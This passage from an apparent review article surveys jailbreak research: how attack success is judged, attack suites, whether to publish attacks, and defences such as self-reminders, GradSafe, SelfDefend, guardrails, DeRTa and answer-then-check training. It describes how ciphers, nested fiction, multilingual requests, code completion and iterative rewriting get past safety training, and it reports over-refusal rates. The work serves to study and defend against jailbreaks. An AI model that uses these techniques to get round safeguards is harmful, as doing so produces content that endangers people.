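The judges agreed much more closely on ciphers, with rates between 1% and 21% for the same model. This may be because Vicuna rarely wrote a readable answer in cipher, so there were few answers they could score differently. For requests in other languages, 16 of the 19 judges gave rates between 12% and 38%, but GPT-5 gave 0% and a classifier from GPTFuzzer, an automated attack, gave 95%. That classifier alone raises the average from 21% to 25%.

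The judges disagreed most about PAIR, an attack in which one model keeps rewriting a request. Twelve judges put its success rate on Vicuna at 94% or more, HarmBench's classifier put it at 18%, and RADAR, a judge designed by the suite's builders, put it at 2%. The builders present RADAR as a step towards an objective standard. The judges were compared only with one another, not with human ratings, so the comparison cannot show whether RADAR is stricter than the others or wrong.

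### Scoring against a checklist

Huang's team at HKUST tried to reduce these disagreements by deciding in advance what a useful answer to each of their 200 requests must contain. For each request they listed things the answer must name and steps it must explain, with an average of 4.3 items per list. Six safety experts reviewed the lists. A model then checks whether each item is present, and the score is the share it finds. The model no longer has to decide what counts as harmful.

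The team began with 1,823 requests from six existing collections and kept or rewrote 200. They dropped requests that models would answer anyway, requests too vague to have a definite answer, and requests that were harmful only in wording. For example, a question about how to "illegally" clear fingerprints is harmful only in wording, because the answer is the same without the word "illegally". They also excluded requests already translated or placed in a story, because they count translation and fiction as attacks and wanted to measure them separately.

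Scores fell sharply. AutoDAN, which uses a model's weights to write its prompts, scored highest, averaging 29.5%, but over only two small Llama models. DeepInception averaged 8.7% over five models, and MultiJail, which attacks through other languages, averaged 2.6%. The table gives their scores on each model.

| Model | DeepInception | MultiJail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18.2% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4% | 5.0% |
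| Llama 2 7B | 6.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.6% | 0.4% |

These percentages are shares of checklist items, so 18.2% does not mean that 18.2% of answers were harmful. Huang and colleagues think earlier judges overrated MultiJail, because answers in less common languages often stray from the question. They think the same judges underrated DeepInception, whose stories surround the harmful part with irrelevant detail. This helps explain why the DeepInception team's judge and the automatic filters gave such different results for the same stories.

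The checklist weights all items equally, although some matter far more to someone planning a crime. The team also scored only the first 512 tokens of each answer. Earlier research had found that success rates settle by that length, but the limit could still lower the score of an attack whose answers begin with a long story.

Checklist scores also depended less on which model did the checking. The paper reports that variance between judges fell by at least 76%, and its figures show drops of 82% to 83% compared with the complete judges from PAIR, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. Some of the drop may be automatic, since judges have less room to disagree when most answers score close to zero.

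Checklists also make better use of a graded scale, whereas scores from PAIR's and StrongREJECT's judges bunched at the two ends. If judges on other graded scales behave the same way, the worked example's assumption that every answer scores 1 or 5 is close to what happens in practice.

### How three attacks became standard tests

An attack suite packages many attacks so that a researcher can run them all on a model in the same way. *TeleAI-Safety*, which has 19 attacks, reports that the 2024 suite EasyJailbreak has 12. The table shows which suites and comparisons include ideas from Hong Kong and Shenzhen.

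| Suite or comparison | Built by | Ciphers | Nested fiction | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GuidedBench* (2025) | HKUST and Lingnan University | – | DeepInception | MultiJail |
| *TeleAI-Safety* (2025) | China Telecom's AI institute and several universities | CipherChat | DeepInception | MultiJail |
| Xu and colleagues (2026) | Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Microsoft | CipherChat | Listed but not run | MultiJail |

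The three original attack papers share no authors with these test suites. The Qatar suite aiXamine also includes CipherChat. Other teams therefore chose the attacks independently, which is better evidence of the attacks' standing than promotion by their inventors would be.

Convenience probably helped these attacks enter standard test suites. Xu's team notes that all three have public code and work through an ordinary chat interface. CipherChat and MultiJail do not need to learn from a model's replies or use a second model to write prompts. On a small Llama 3 model, a cipher attack took about 3,900 tokens and 30 seconds per request, while the attack that used the most tokens, out of 13, took about 444,000.

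In all three cases the language test is MultiJail rather than CUHK's XSafety, perhaps because MultiJail includes a ready-made deliberate attack. As a result, multilingual safety is more visible in jailbreak suites than CUHK's benchmark for it.

*TeleAI-Safety* draws on requests from *GuidedBench* and adopts similar rules for filtering them, but its 19 judges do not include the *GuidedBench* checklist.

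### What a place in a suite does

A suite tests every attack with the same requests, models and judges, so readers can compare its attacks fairly. Comparisons between suites are much less reliable. Xu's team and *TeleAI-Safety* both tested the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and reported the success rates below.

| Attack | Xu and colleagues | *TeleAI-Safety* |
|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 87.5% | 38% |
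| ReNeLLM | 82.0% | 33% |
| PAIR | 51.0% | 58% |
| MultiJail | 35.0% | 2% |
| CipherChat | 14.0% | 34% |

One team would conclude that this model is more vulnerable to unfamiliar languages than to ciphers, and the other would conclude the opposite. The teams used different requests and judges, and they may have set up the attacks differently. Two teams that report results under the same attack name may not have run the same test.

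A test suite also keeps each attack in the form it had when it was added, so developers can train their models against it. In tests by Xu's team, MultiJail succeeded on 68.5% of requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 2.0% against o1-mini. The success rate of GPTFuzzer, which varies known jailbreak prompts, fell from 92.5% on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 1.0% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Xu's team concludes that models released since 2025 are clearly more robust, but one of its results conflicts with this. Qwen3-235B, released in 2025, gave harmful answers to 61.8% of requests on average across the 13 attacks, slightly more than GPT-3.5 Turbo's 59.2%. Newer models resist old attacks only if their developers have worked to block them.

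An attack's age also matters less than the variety of its prompts. ReNeLLM and CipherChat both date from 2023, but ReNeLLM still worked on most requests against o1-mini, while CipherChat almost always failed. Because ReNeLLM rewords each request, a developer cannot simply collect its prompts and train the model to refuse them. Xu's team estimates that CipherChat and MultiJail each produce fewer than ten variants of a request.

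A model with a low average may therefore still be vulnerable to attacks outside the suite. In *TeleAI-Safety*, OpenAI's o1 had the second-lowest average (21%) of the nine commercial models, but Morpheus, an attack that adapts over several turns of conversation, succeeded against it 73% of the time. The suite's builders invented Morpheus, so they had a reason to present it favorably. However, Xu's team found much the same with an attack that others had invented. ActorBreaker, which also works over several turns, succeeded on 53% of requests against o1-mini, while seven of the 13 attacks stayed below 10% on that model.

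Hong, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *SoK: Taxonomy and Evaluation of Prompt Security in Large Language Models* that most public collections of jailbreak prompts also contain too many early single-message attacks and too few newer kinds. Their own collection, JailbreakDB, has 445,752 jailbreak examples from 14 existing sources. Its size makes it useful for training detectors, but it may have some of the same imbalance.

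### Whether to publish attacks

Yuan's team released its code and described its method in full. In an ethics statement, they accepted that others could use the work to produce harmful content, but argued that making systems more robust depends on discussing their weaknesses openly.

The later history of CipherChat supports the case for publishing attacks in one respect. Researchers in Shanghai, Beijing and Doha could test new models with the attack only because it was public, and they found weaknesses that developers had left in place, even in GPT-5. The basic idea was also circulating before the paper, which cites a 2023 Twitter post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak about getting past GPT-4's safeguards with Morse code. Withholding the paper would not have hidden the weakness, although the published code made it easier to exploit.

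One argument against publishing attacks is that an attacker needs only one gap, while a developer has to close all of them. Xu's team also counts far fewer papers on defence than on attack. Most published attacks need only a chat window, so people who could never have devised one can copy it. Publication also doesn't guarantee a fix. CipherChat still often worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released about a year and a half after the paper appeared.

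Publication may also expose weaker models to attacks that researchers developed on stronger ones. Xu's team wrote prompts against four models and tried them on three others. For PAIR and two other attacks, the ratio of success on the new models to success on the original ones averaged above 1. The ratio can mislead. One of these attacks succeeded on only 11% of requests after the transfer, and its ratio was high because it had done even worse on some of the original models. CipherChat transferred worst of the 13 attacks, at 3.7%. Smaller models often cannot decode its ciphers, so publishing the attack probably put them at little extra risk.

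The case for publishing cipher attacks looks stronger than the case against. The balance is less clear for tools that generate new attacks automatically, because they are harder to train against and work on more models. Success rates cannot settle the question because they do not measure how much an answer would help a criminal. If Huang's checklist scores are right, earlier success rates exaggerated the danger of many published attacks, at least on the models of 2023 and 2024. When the same attack succeeds on a more capable model, the answer may be more complete.

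Huang's team put its code online but requires people to register and get approval before they can see the dataset. The team argues that its material is already public or easy to infer, but a checklist of what a complete harmful answer contains is more sensitive than the request itself. Restricting access, however, makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the items are well chosen.

Xu's team recommends coordinated disclosure, in which researchers tell developers about a weakness before publishing it, and an open repository of attacks and defences that the field keeps up to date. The SUSTech teams had already warned Meta and OpenAI in this way. Early warning gives a company time to retrain the model behind its own website, but Meta cannot change copies of Llama that people have already downloaded.

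## Safety reminders, detectors and guardrails

A company that builds a product on another developer's chatbot usually cannot retrain the model, and the developer may want a faster fix than retraining when a new attack appears. Researchers at HKUST have worked on defences that don't change the model's weights. Some of these defences add text to the user's message, while others check the message or the answer and block anything that looks harmful.

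### A reminder around the user's message

In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) placed an instruction before each user's message, asking ChatGPT to act responsibly and avoid harmful or misleading content, and a similar reminder after it. The operator of a service can add both automatically, without access to the model's weights. The team, from HKUST, Microsoft Research Asia and other institutions, took the idea partly from psychology, where people use reminders to keep to a habit, and partly from jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks tell ChatGPT that it has entered a mode without rules, so the researchers reasoned that instructions around the user's message could put it in a responsible mode.

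For the test, they took 76 jailbreak prompts from a public website and kept the 58 that worked on ChatGPT more than 20% of the time. They combined each prompt with ten harmful instructions to make 580 messages, and ran each message five times on each model.

| Model | Attack success without reminder | With reminder | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.21% | 19.34% | 71% |
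| GPT-4 | 20.00% | 4.65% | 77% |
| Llama 2 | 14.17% | 4.97% | 65% |
| Vicuna | 86.69% | 69.62% | 20% |

The team chose prompts that worked on ChatGPT, so the 67.21% success rate is higher than an average jailbreak from the website would have achieved. This selection affects the measured reductions less, because each model received the same messages with and without the reminder.

The reminder helped Vicuna far less than the other three models. Its developers had fine-tuned it from Llama without much emphasis on safety, and the researchers think a reminder can only bring out values that a model has already learnt. The other three models all had substantial safety training, which fits this explanation, but four models are too few to settle the question.

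The reminder worked best when placed both before and after the user's message. A single reminder protected ChatGPT better before the message than after it. Praising ChatGPT for being responsible worked slightly better than warning it, and a wording improved with GPT-4's help did better than the researchers' own.

The team also tested attempts to extract email addresses. On a set of common addresses, a jailbreak prompt got ChatGPT to reveal an address in 62.6% of cases, and the reminder cut this to 21.0%. When the attack also included a fake reply in which ChatGPT appeared to have agreed already, the reminder only cut the rate from 93.2% to 80.0%.

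To look for side effects, the researchers compared ChatGPT's scores on 12 ordinary language tasks with and without the reminder. Ten scores changed by less than two points in either direction. The largest drop, from 72.9% to 69.0% accuracy, was in judging whether one sentence follows from another, apparently because ChatGPT chose "neutral" more often. None of the tasks tests for over-refusal, where a model refuses questions that only sound harmful. The researchers also found that the reminder made ChatGPT talk more about its own responsibility, which could annoy users.

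In a separate test, Li and colleagues at HKBU tried self-reminders against their nested stories. GPT-4's harmfulness score fell from 41.6% to 21.6%, close to complete refusal, but GPT-3.5's rose from 55.6% to 60.4%. The rise may be chance, but the reminder clearly did not help GPT-3.5, which had improved so much in the original test.

The type of attack may explain the difference. In the original test, 57 of the 58 prompts told ChatGPT to play a character who was free of the usual rules. A reminder about responsibility directly contradicts that role, but it has less to contradict in a nested story.

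### Detecting a harmful request from gradients

A reminder leaves the decision to the chatbot, while a detector makes a separate decision about each request. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector based on gradients, which developers use in training to decide how to adjust a model's weights. A gradient is a list with one number for each weight, showing how a small change to that weight would affect the model's error on a given text. GradSafe uses gradients without changing the weights.

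The method pairs each request with the one-word reply "Sure". If the request is harmful, safety training has made this reply unlikely, and training the model to give it would partly undo that safety training. The researchers expected gradients for harmful requests to point in similar directions on certain weights, while those for harmless requests would not. The method has three steps:

1. Compute the gradients for two harmful and two harmless example requests, and divide them by the rows and columns of the model's tables of weights. Llama 2's smallest version has about 2.5 million of these slices.
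2. Keep the slices that separate the two kinds of request best. The team used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite ways, and kept slices with a gap of more than 1 between harmful and harmless examples. This left about 12% of the rows and 4% of the columns.
3. For a new request *x*, compute score(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ cos(*gᵢ*(*x*), *rᵢ*), where *n* is the number of slices kept, *gᵢ*(*x*) is the new request's gradient on slice *i*, and *rᵢ* is the average gradient of the harmful examples there. If the score is above 0.25, block the request.

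The team tested GradSafe on ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, and XSTest, which has 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones designed to identify overly cautious models. In the table, precision is the share of flagged requests that were unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe requests the detector flagged.

| Detector | ToxicChat precision | ToxicChat recall | XSTest precision | XSTest recall |
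|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe, using Llama 2 | 75.3% | 66.7% | 85.6% | 95.0% |
| LlamaGuard | 74.4% | 39.6% | 81.3% | 82.5% |
| Llama 2, asked for a verdict | 24.1% | 82.2% | 50.9% | 99.0% |
| GPT-4, asked for a verdict | 47.5% | 83.1% | 87.8% | 97.0% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 81.5% | 14.5% | 87.8% | 43.0% |

Based on the XSTest figures, Llama 2 wrongly flagged about 191 of the 250 safe requests when the team simply asked it to judge them, while GradSafe, using the same model, flagged about 32. GradSafe needed only four examples and also beat LlamaGuard, which Meta had trained on about 10,000.

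However, the team used "unsafe" and "jailbreak" to mean the same thing, and neither test set consists mainly of jailbreaks. A detector could recognise plain harmful requests and still miss disguised ones. GradSafe also needs the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on GPT-4.

The detector also relies on the model's safety training. When the researchers replaced the chat version of Llama 2 with the version that had only been pretrained, a combined measure of precision and recall on XSTest fell from 0.936 to 0.574. Perfect detection would score 1 and random guessing about 0.44. Together with the weak result for reminders on Vicuna, this suggests that both defences rely on safety training the model already has.

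### A second model that checks the request

*SelfDefend* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used a second language model as the detector. The idea comes from software security, where a program can keep a protected second copy of important addresses in memory to detect when an attacker has overwritten the originals. Most of the researchers, including Shuai Wang, were at HKUST, and they presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2025.

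SelfDefend sends each request to the chatbot and a checker at the same time, and holds back the chatbot's answer until the checker has finished. If the checker finds nothing wrong, it outputs "No" and the system releases the answer. Otherwise the user gets a refusal that names the harmful part of the request. The direct version of the checker looks for a harmful passage in the request, while the intent version first summarises what the user really wants and then judges the summary.

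The researchers first had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each check the requests it received. On average over ten attacks, GPT-4 answered 31.5% of jailbreaks but missed only 7.1% when it checked them with the direct method. GPT-3.5 answered 65.5% and missed 88.3% with the direct method, so it was worse at spotting jailbreaks than at refusing them. The intent method reduced its misses to 32.3%, apparently because a weaker model needs to work out the purpose of a request before it can judge it.

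Running GPT-4 on every message is expensive, so the team trained a small Llama 2 model to reproduce its judgments on 38,961 requests from an Anthropic dataset. The table shows how well the trained checkers protected GPT-3.5 against five of the attacks.

| Attack on GPT-3.5 | No defence | Direct checker | Intent checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts collected online | 25.6% | 11.1% | 12.5% |
| Computed strings of text (GCG) | 56.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
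| Repeated rewriting (PAIR) | 72.0% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Splitting the request into parts (DrAttack) | 78.0% | 62.0% | 16.0% |
| Requests in Bengali (MultiJail) | 39.3% | 30.2% | 26.0% |

DrAttack breaks a request into innocent-looking pieces, so the direct checker has little to detect. The intent checker performs much better because it reconstructs the meaning of the request. Both were weak in Bengali. On their own, the direct checker let through 74.9% of the Bengali requests and the intent checker 57.8%, so GPT-3.5's own refusals provided much of the protection. The training requests were all in English, and the gap in safety training across languages seems to have carried over to the checkers.

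SelfDefend did better than seven other defences in 55 of 60 combinations of attack and model. But for most attacks, the team judged answers by looking for refusal phrases, a method that often counts harmless answers as successful attacks.

SelfDefend added little delay because its checker runs while the chatbot is writing. The delay averaged 0.032 seconds for the direct version and 0.077 for the intent version, compared with 0.51 for LlamaGuard. SmoothLLM, a defence that sends the chatbot several altered copies of each request, added 21.8 seconds. SelfDefend's main extra requirement is the computing power to run a second model.

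### Comparing guardrails

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) compared nine guardrails, four of them in two versions, for a total of 13 in *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*. Lingnan University's publication record lists the review in the proceedings of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy for May 2026. Five of the six authors also wrote SelfDefend, so the review is an independent test of GradSafe but not of SelfDefend. The sixth, Wenxuan Wang, is the first author of XSafety.

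The review classifies guardrails by six features:

- **Timing.** A guardrail can act before the chatbot answers, while it is processing the request, or after it has written the answer. SelfDefend checks the request and GradSafe reads the chatbot's internal calculations.
- **Technique.** It can use fixed rules, a statistical method such as GradSafe's, or a language model such as SelfDefend's checker.
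- **Scope.** It can examine words and phrases, a whole message, or a conversation.
- **Reactivity.** Some guardrails only inspect a message, while others, such as SmoothLLM, alter it to see whether the result changes.
- **Access.** GradSafe needs the chatbot's weights, but SelfDefend does not.
- **Explanation.** SelfDefend can show the user which part of a request it objected to.

Self-reminders fall outside the classification because they change the prompt instead of checking it.

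In the preprint of the review, the team ran nine attacks on Llama 3 and Vicuna, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives average attack success rates for some of the guardrails. The last two columns are scores for extra delay and for false alarms on harmless requests, with 1 for the best of the 13 versions and 0 for the worst.

| Guardrail | Attack success, Llama 3 | Attack success, Vicuna | Speed score | False-alarm score |
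|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 64.9% | – | – |
| GradSafe | 22.4% | 63.9% | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| LlamaGuard, checking answers | 22.5% | 50.3% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | 34.3% | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| SelfDefend, direct | 16.0% | 24.0% | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| SelfDefend, intent | 15.0% | 19.9% | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| WildGuard, checking requests | 14.3% | 18.5% | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| WildGuard, checking answers | 15.8% | 22.5% | 0.74 | 0.91 |
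| GuardReasoner, checking requests | 13.5% | 15.6% | 0.18 | 0.56 |

GradSafe made almost no difference to Vicuna or Llama 3. It let through 99.5% of attacks on Vicuna. The reviewers attribute this to GradSafe's reliance on the chatbot's own safety training, which is weak in Vicuna. That explanation fits Llama 3 less well, because its safety training is strong and it still gained little. The disguised requests in this test may be harder to detect than the plainer ones in XSTest.

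GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, blocked attacks best but was among the slowest. The reviewers conclude that no guardrail is best on every measure and the right choice depends on how an operator will use it.

They also rank the guardrails by averaging two scores for safety, two for compute use and one for false alarms. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, comes first. LlamaGuard comes second when it checks answers, although it lowered the attack success rate on Llama 3 by only 1.2 percentage points. A guardrail that blocks very few attacks can rank highly because it uses little compute and raises few false alarms. The separate scores are therefore more useful than the ranking to anyone choosing a guardrail.

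### The cost of false alarms

Even a low rate of blocking harmless requests can affect many users, because most people who use a chatbot are not attacking it. Adding the direct version of SelfDefend reduced the share of 805 everyday requests that GPT-4 answered from 97.3% to 94.7%. If 10 of every 1,000 requests to a service were harmful, a drop of that size would mean about 26 more refusals of harmless requests per 1,000.

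The guardrail review also ran a harder test than everyday requests, using 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound harmful. For example, someone about to clean a bathroom might ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. The direct version of SelfDefend blocked 22.1% of the OR-Bench prompts, the highest rate of any guardrail in the test. The intent version blocked far fewer, presumably because summarising a request makes the checker less likely to block it over an alarming phrase.

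Checking the answer as well as the request also reduces wrongful blocking. WildGuard, a moderation model, wrongly blocked more than 10% of the OR-Bench prompts when it checked only the request, and fewer than 5% when it also checked the answer. An answer that explains how to store chemicals safely, for example, makes it much clearer that the question was harmless. But the guardrail can't check the answer until the chatbot has finished writing it, so the user waits longer.

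### Attackers who know about the defence

A defence may block every known attack and still fail against someone who designs a new one to get round it. The self-reminder team wrote two such attacks, which told ChatGPT to ignore instructions outside the user's message. The reminder generally still worked, although small changes in wording affected the results. This was a mild test, because the researchers wrote both attacks by hand and did not keep improving them until one worked.

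The GradSafe team did not report testing its detector against an attacker who knew about it. The team acknowledged that publishing the code might help people develop such attacks.

The SelfDefend team ran PAIR and two other automated attacks against the whole system, so that each attack could adjust to refusals from both the checker and the chatbot. The attacks succeeded on 0% to 27% of requests, depending on the attack, the chatbot and the checker.

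In a harder test on Llama 2, the researchers used prompts that each contained separate attacks on the chatbot and the checker. Averaged over three attacks, these prompts succeeded on 19.3% of requests against the direct version and 2.3% against the intent version. The intent checker may be harder to fool because the attack has to make it write a false summary as well as a false verdict.

The team also used the checkers' own weights to compute text that would get past them, which worked on 8% and 9% of attempts against the two checkers and on every attempt against LlamaGuard. Another method added distracting text to make the checker answer "No", and it worked on 21% of requests with the direct version and 17% with the intent version. The researchers consider these rates low, though about one harmful request in five or six still got past the checker.

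All of these attacks put the whole request into one message. The guardrail review also tested X-Teaming, in which several cooperating models plan a conversation and adapt it to the replies. Against Llama 3, it succeeded on 91% of requests without a guardrail, 97% with the direct version of SelfDefend and 94% with the intent version. The small increases are probably chance, since the attack wrote new conversations each time. Only Gradient Cuff, another gradient-based detector, lowered the rate much, to 64%, but on Vicuna the attack succeeded against it 93% of the time.

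SelfDefend reads one message at a time, and each message in a multi-turn attack can look harmless. The reviewers therefore expected better results from guardrails that also read the chatbot's replies. They tested LlamaGuard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner, but X-Teaming still succeeded against Llama 3 on at least 95% of requests with each.

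## Training models to refuse at any point in an answer

Reminders, detectors and guardrails don't change a model's weights, and some of them work badly on models with little safety training. Two groups instead changed how models are trained. A team from CUHK-Shenzhen, Tencent and CUHK taught models to break off a harmful answer partway through. Researchers at HKBU and ByteDance taught models to draft an answer privately and check it before replying. Both methods are based on the idea that a harmful request is easier to recognise once the model has started to answer it.

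### Refusals at the start of an answer

Safety training data pairs harmful requests with refusals that nearly always open with words such as "Sorry" or "I cannot". *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* introduced the term refusal position bias for this tendency to refuse only in the first words of an answer. A model trained on such data gets no practice at refusing once it has started to answer.

The team tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's safety-trained model, on 800 harmful prompts spread over six attacks. A refusal word appeared within the first five tokens (words or pieces of words) in 478 responses, and first appeared later in only two. The 70-billion-parameter version gave similar results, with 441 early refusals and two late ones. Some of the remaining responses may have been irrelevant rather than harmful, but a model that did not refuse within the first five tokens almost never refused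 later.

The bias causes two problems. First, the model has to decide whether to refuse based on the request alone, which may not contain enough information. One of the six attacks hides the request in a code-completion task, and the harmful question appears only as the model fills in the code. Second, the training data contains no examples of stopping after a bad start, so an attack that gets a model past its first few words has got past most of its safety training. This may be why SeqAR depended so heavily on its instructions about how to open a reply.

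### Decoupled refusal training

The team's remedy is decoupled refusal training, or DeRTa. Each training example contains a harmful request, a safe answer and a harmful answer. Training uses these examples in two ways.

1. It cuts the harmful answer off at a random length and places that piece in front of the safe answer. The model learns to go from the harmful piece to a refusal.
2. It goes through the whole harmful answer and, at every position, trains the model to make "sorry" the next token.

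Each use supplies one term of the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

L(θ) = −E[log P(r | q, h₁…hₖ)] − E[Σₜ log P(sorry | q, h₁…hₜ₋₁)]

- θ stands for the model's weights, and P for the probability that the model gives to a piece of text.
- q is the harmful request, r the safe answer and h the harmful answer, which is n tokens long.
- k is a random number from 0 to n, so h₁…hₖ is a harmful opening of random length, which may be empty.
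- t runs over every position from 1 to n, and h₁…hₜ₋₁ is the part of the harmful answer before position t.
- E is the average over the training examples.

The minus signs make the loss fall as the safe answer and the word "sorry" become more probable. The harmful tokens appear only as context, to the right of the vertical bar, so the loss does not train the model to write them.

In this example, the harmful answer is four placeholder tokens, A B C D, the safe answer starts with "Sorry", and k is 2. The table counts refusal targets, which are the places where the model is trained to output a refusal word next.

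| Harmful tokens already written | Ordinary training | Prefix term only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A B | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A B C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A B C D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The prefix term moves the single refusal target to a random place without adding any others. The second term adds one for every token of the harmful answer, so a 200-token answer would give 201 targets with both terms together and one under ordinary training.

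The team took 3,000 harmful requests from an existing collection and had GPT-3.5 write the safe answers. To get harmful answers, they retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 330 harmful examples until it complied. They mixed the 3,000 requests and their answers with 60,000 ordinary examples. Because each DeRTa example contains two answers, they gave the models with ordinary safety training 6,000 harmful requests with safe answers to keep the comparison fair.

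### Results under attack

The table gives attack success rates for a version of Llama-3-70B that the team trained from Meta's base model. People judged the answers by hand, on 200 harmful questions for most attacks and 50 for the two that needed a lot of computation. The team devised the text-continuation attack, which presents the request as a text for the model to continue.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Prefix term only | Second term only | Both terms |
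|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | 86.0% | 88.0% | 28.0% | 21.5% |
| Repeated rewriting (PAIR) | 76.0% | 78.0% | 36.0% | 24.0% |
| Prompts collected online | 41.0% | 35.5% | 6.5% | 1.5% |
| SelfCipher | 51.5% | 21.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Text continuation | 95.0% | 25.0% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Automated search (AutoDAN) | 74.0% | 36.0% | 12.0% | 2.0% |
| Average | 70.6% | 47.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |

The second term accounts for most of the improvement in safety. The prefix term alone helps a great deal against text continuation, where the model is already partway into an answer, but does nothing against code completion. The team attributes this to code being unlike anything in the safety data. Including harmful answers in the data is also not enough by itself. Direct preference optimisation, given the same safe and harmful answers, improved safety against most of the attacks but not against code completion.

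Meta's finished product, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, was safer to begin with. Attacks on it succeeded 34.9% of the time on average, mostly through text continuation (90.0%) and code completion (80.5%), and less often through PAIR (36.0%). DeRTa cut the average to 2.2%. For a large Mistral model, the paper's results table implies a fall from 77.1% to 12.6%, but the text gives 79.1% and 8.7%.

After DeRTa training, code completion attacks still succeeded on 21.5% of requests and PAIR on 24.0%. On the Mistral model, both attacks still succeeded on about a third of requests. On the instruct version, the success rate for code completion fell to 5.5%, so DeRTa seems to work best on top of thorough conventional safety training.

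With ordinary training, only 20% of refusal words came after the start of the answer, compared with 50% to 55% under DeRTa. With the second term, 22.3% of responses had a refusal word after the thirtieth token. A late refusal is little use if the model has already given the instructions, so the team recounted the results, counting any harmful step as a failure. In almost all cases, the model had stopped before giving one.

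Usefulness hardly changed on the team's main measures. The average score on tests of mathematics, knowledge and general instructions fell from 81.9 to 81.4 for the model trained from the base version, and from 89.3 to 87.0 for the one trained from the instruct version.

DeRTa raised the over-refusal rate on XSTest from 18.8% with ordinary training to 64.0%. Adding 200 XSTest questions to the training data brought the rate down to 18.0%, but raised the average attack success rate from 8.8% to 13.2%. The team measured the improvement on the rest of XSTest, so the model had trained on the same kind of questions it was tested on. Training on borderline examples can reverse the increase in over-refusal, but a developer would need a wider range of them than one benchmark supplies.

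To check whether the model had merely learnt to write "sorry" somewhere, the team also tried an answer that opens with an apology and then offers to help anyway. The model stayed safe on every question. The team wrote only one such pattern by hand and did not test multi-turn conversations.

### Shallow safety training

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), by Xiangyu Qi and others, reached a similar conclusion at about the same time. Qi's team studied the base and safety-trained versions of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 2, and found that safety training mainly affected the first few tokens of a response, a pattern known as shallow safety training. The CUHK-Shenzhen team found a matching pattern in the training data, where refusals come at the start of the examples.

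Qi's team proposed training on examples that begin harmfully and then turn to a refusal, which closely resembles DeRTa's prefix term. They also proposed a fine-tuning method that protects the model's behaviour on the early tokens, so that later training cannot easily undo its safety.

The CUHK-Shenzhen team included Qi's training examples in their comparison. Text-continuation attacks succeeded 25.0% of the time against Qi's method, the same rate as against the prefix term alone, and 4.0% of the time against both terms together. Code-completion attacks succeeded at least 73.0% of the time against every rival method. These figures come from DeRTa's developers, but they agree with the developers' own test of the two terms, in which training on a single switch from harm to refusal per example was not enough to protect against code completion.

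### Drafting an answer, then checking it

DeRTa lets a model recognise a harmful answer while writing it in front of the user. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) moves this step into the private working that reasoning models write before they reply. Chentao Cao, a member of Bo Han's group at HKBU, did the work at ByteDance. In the paper's method, answer-then-check, the model first summarises in one to five sentences what it would answer, even if the request is harmful. It then compares the summary with a safety policy and either answers or refuses. The user sees only the final answer or refusal.

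Suppose a prompt tells a long story about a locksmith's apprentice and ends with a request for a scene at a neighbour's door. A two-sentence summary would show that the answer explains how to break in, even though the request may look like fiction.

The team built 80,426 training examples, starting from a public collection of plain and disguised requests and adding more with three known attacks. An uncensored model answered the harmful requests. An ordinary model answered the harmless ones and summarised the answers to both kinds, and a third model wrote the checks. Over half of the examples (45,251) are harmless, and most of those are written in the style of a jailbreak. They teach the model that an odd format alone is not a reason to refuse, which DeRTa's original data did not do.

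The table shows results for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT collection. The average includes the plain requests as well as the attacks. The second version adds reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for safe drafts, for safe answers and for not refusing harmless requests. STAIR is another method that trains models to reason about safety.

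| Defence | PAIR | DeepInception | Average attack success | Wrongly refused on XSTest | Reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 73.8% | 47.6% | 49.9% | 6.4% | 61.9% |
| LlamaGuard filter | 49.2% | 2.2% | 21.9% | 6.4% | 61.6% |
| STAIR | 57.8% | 1.3% | 18.0% | 36.0% | 61.4% |
| Answer-then-check | 30.4% | 0.6% | 9.5% | 2.8% | 59.8% |
| Answer-then-check with reinforcement learning | 3.2% | 0% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 57.6% |

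LlamaGuard judged these answers and had also supplied the safety rewards in the reinforcement learning, which could make the last row look better than it should. However, HarmBench's classifier, which had no part in the training, also put the average under 1%. The gains extended to attacks outside the training data, which included PAIR but not DeepInception, HKBU's own attack from 2023, or TAP, an automated search for prompts. TAP's success rate fell from 57.5% to 15.0% with answer-then-check and to 0.3% with reinforcement learning.

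Answer-then-check reduces both attack success and wrongful refusals, which few of the defences in the earlier sections did. However, Llama's score on the reasoning tests (mathematics, coding and general knowledge) fell by two points, and by four with reinforcement learning.

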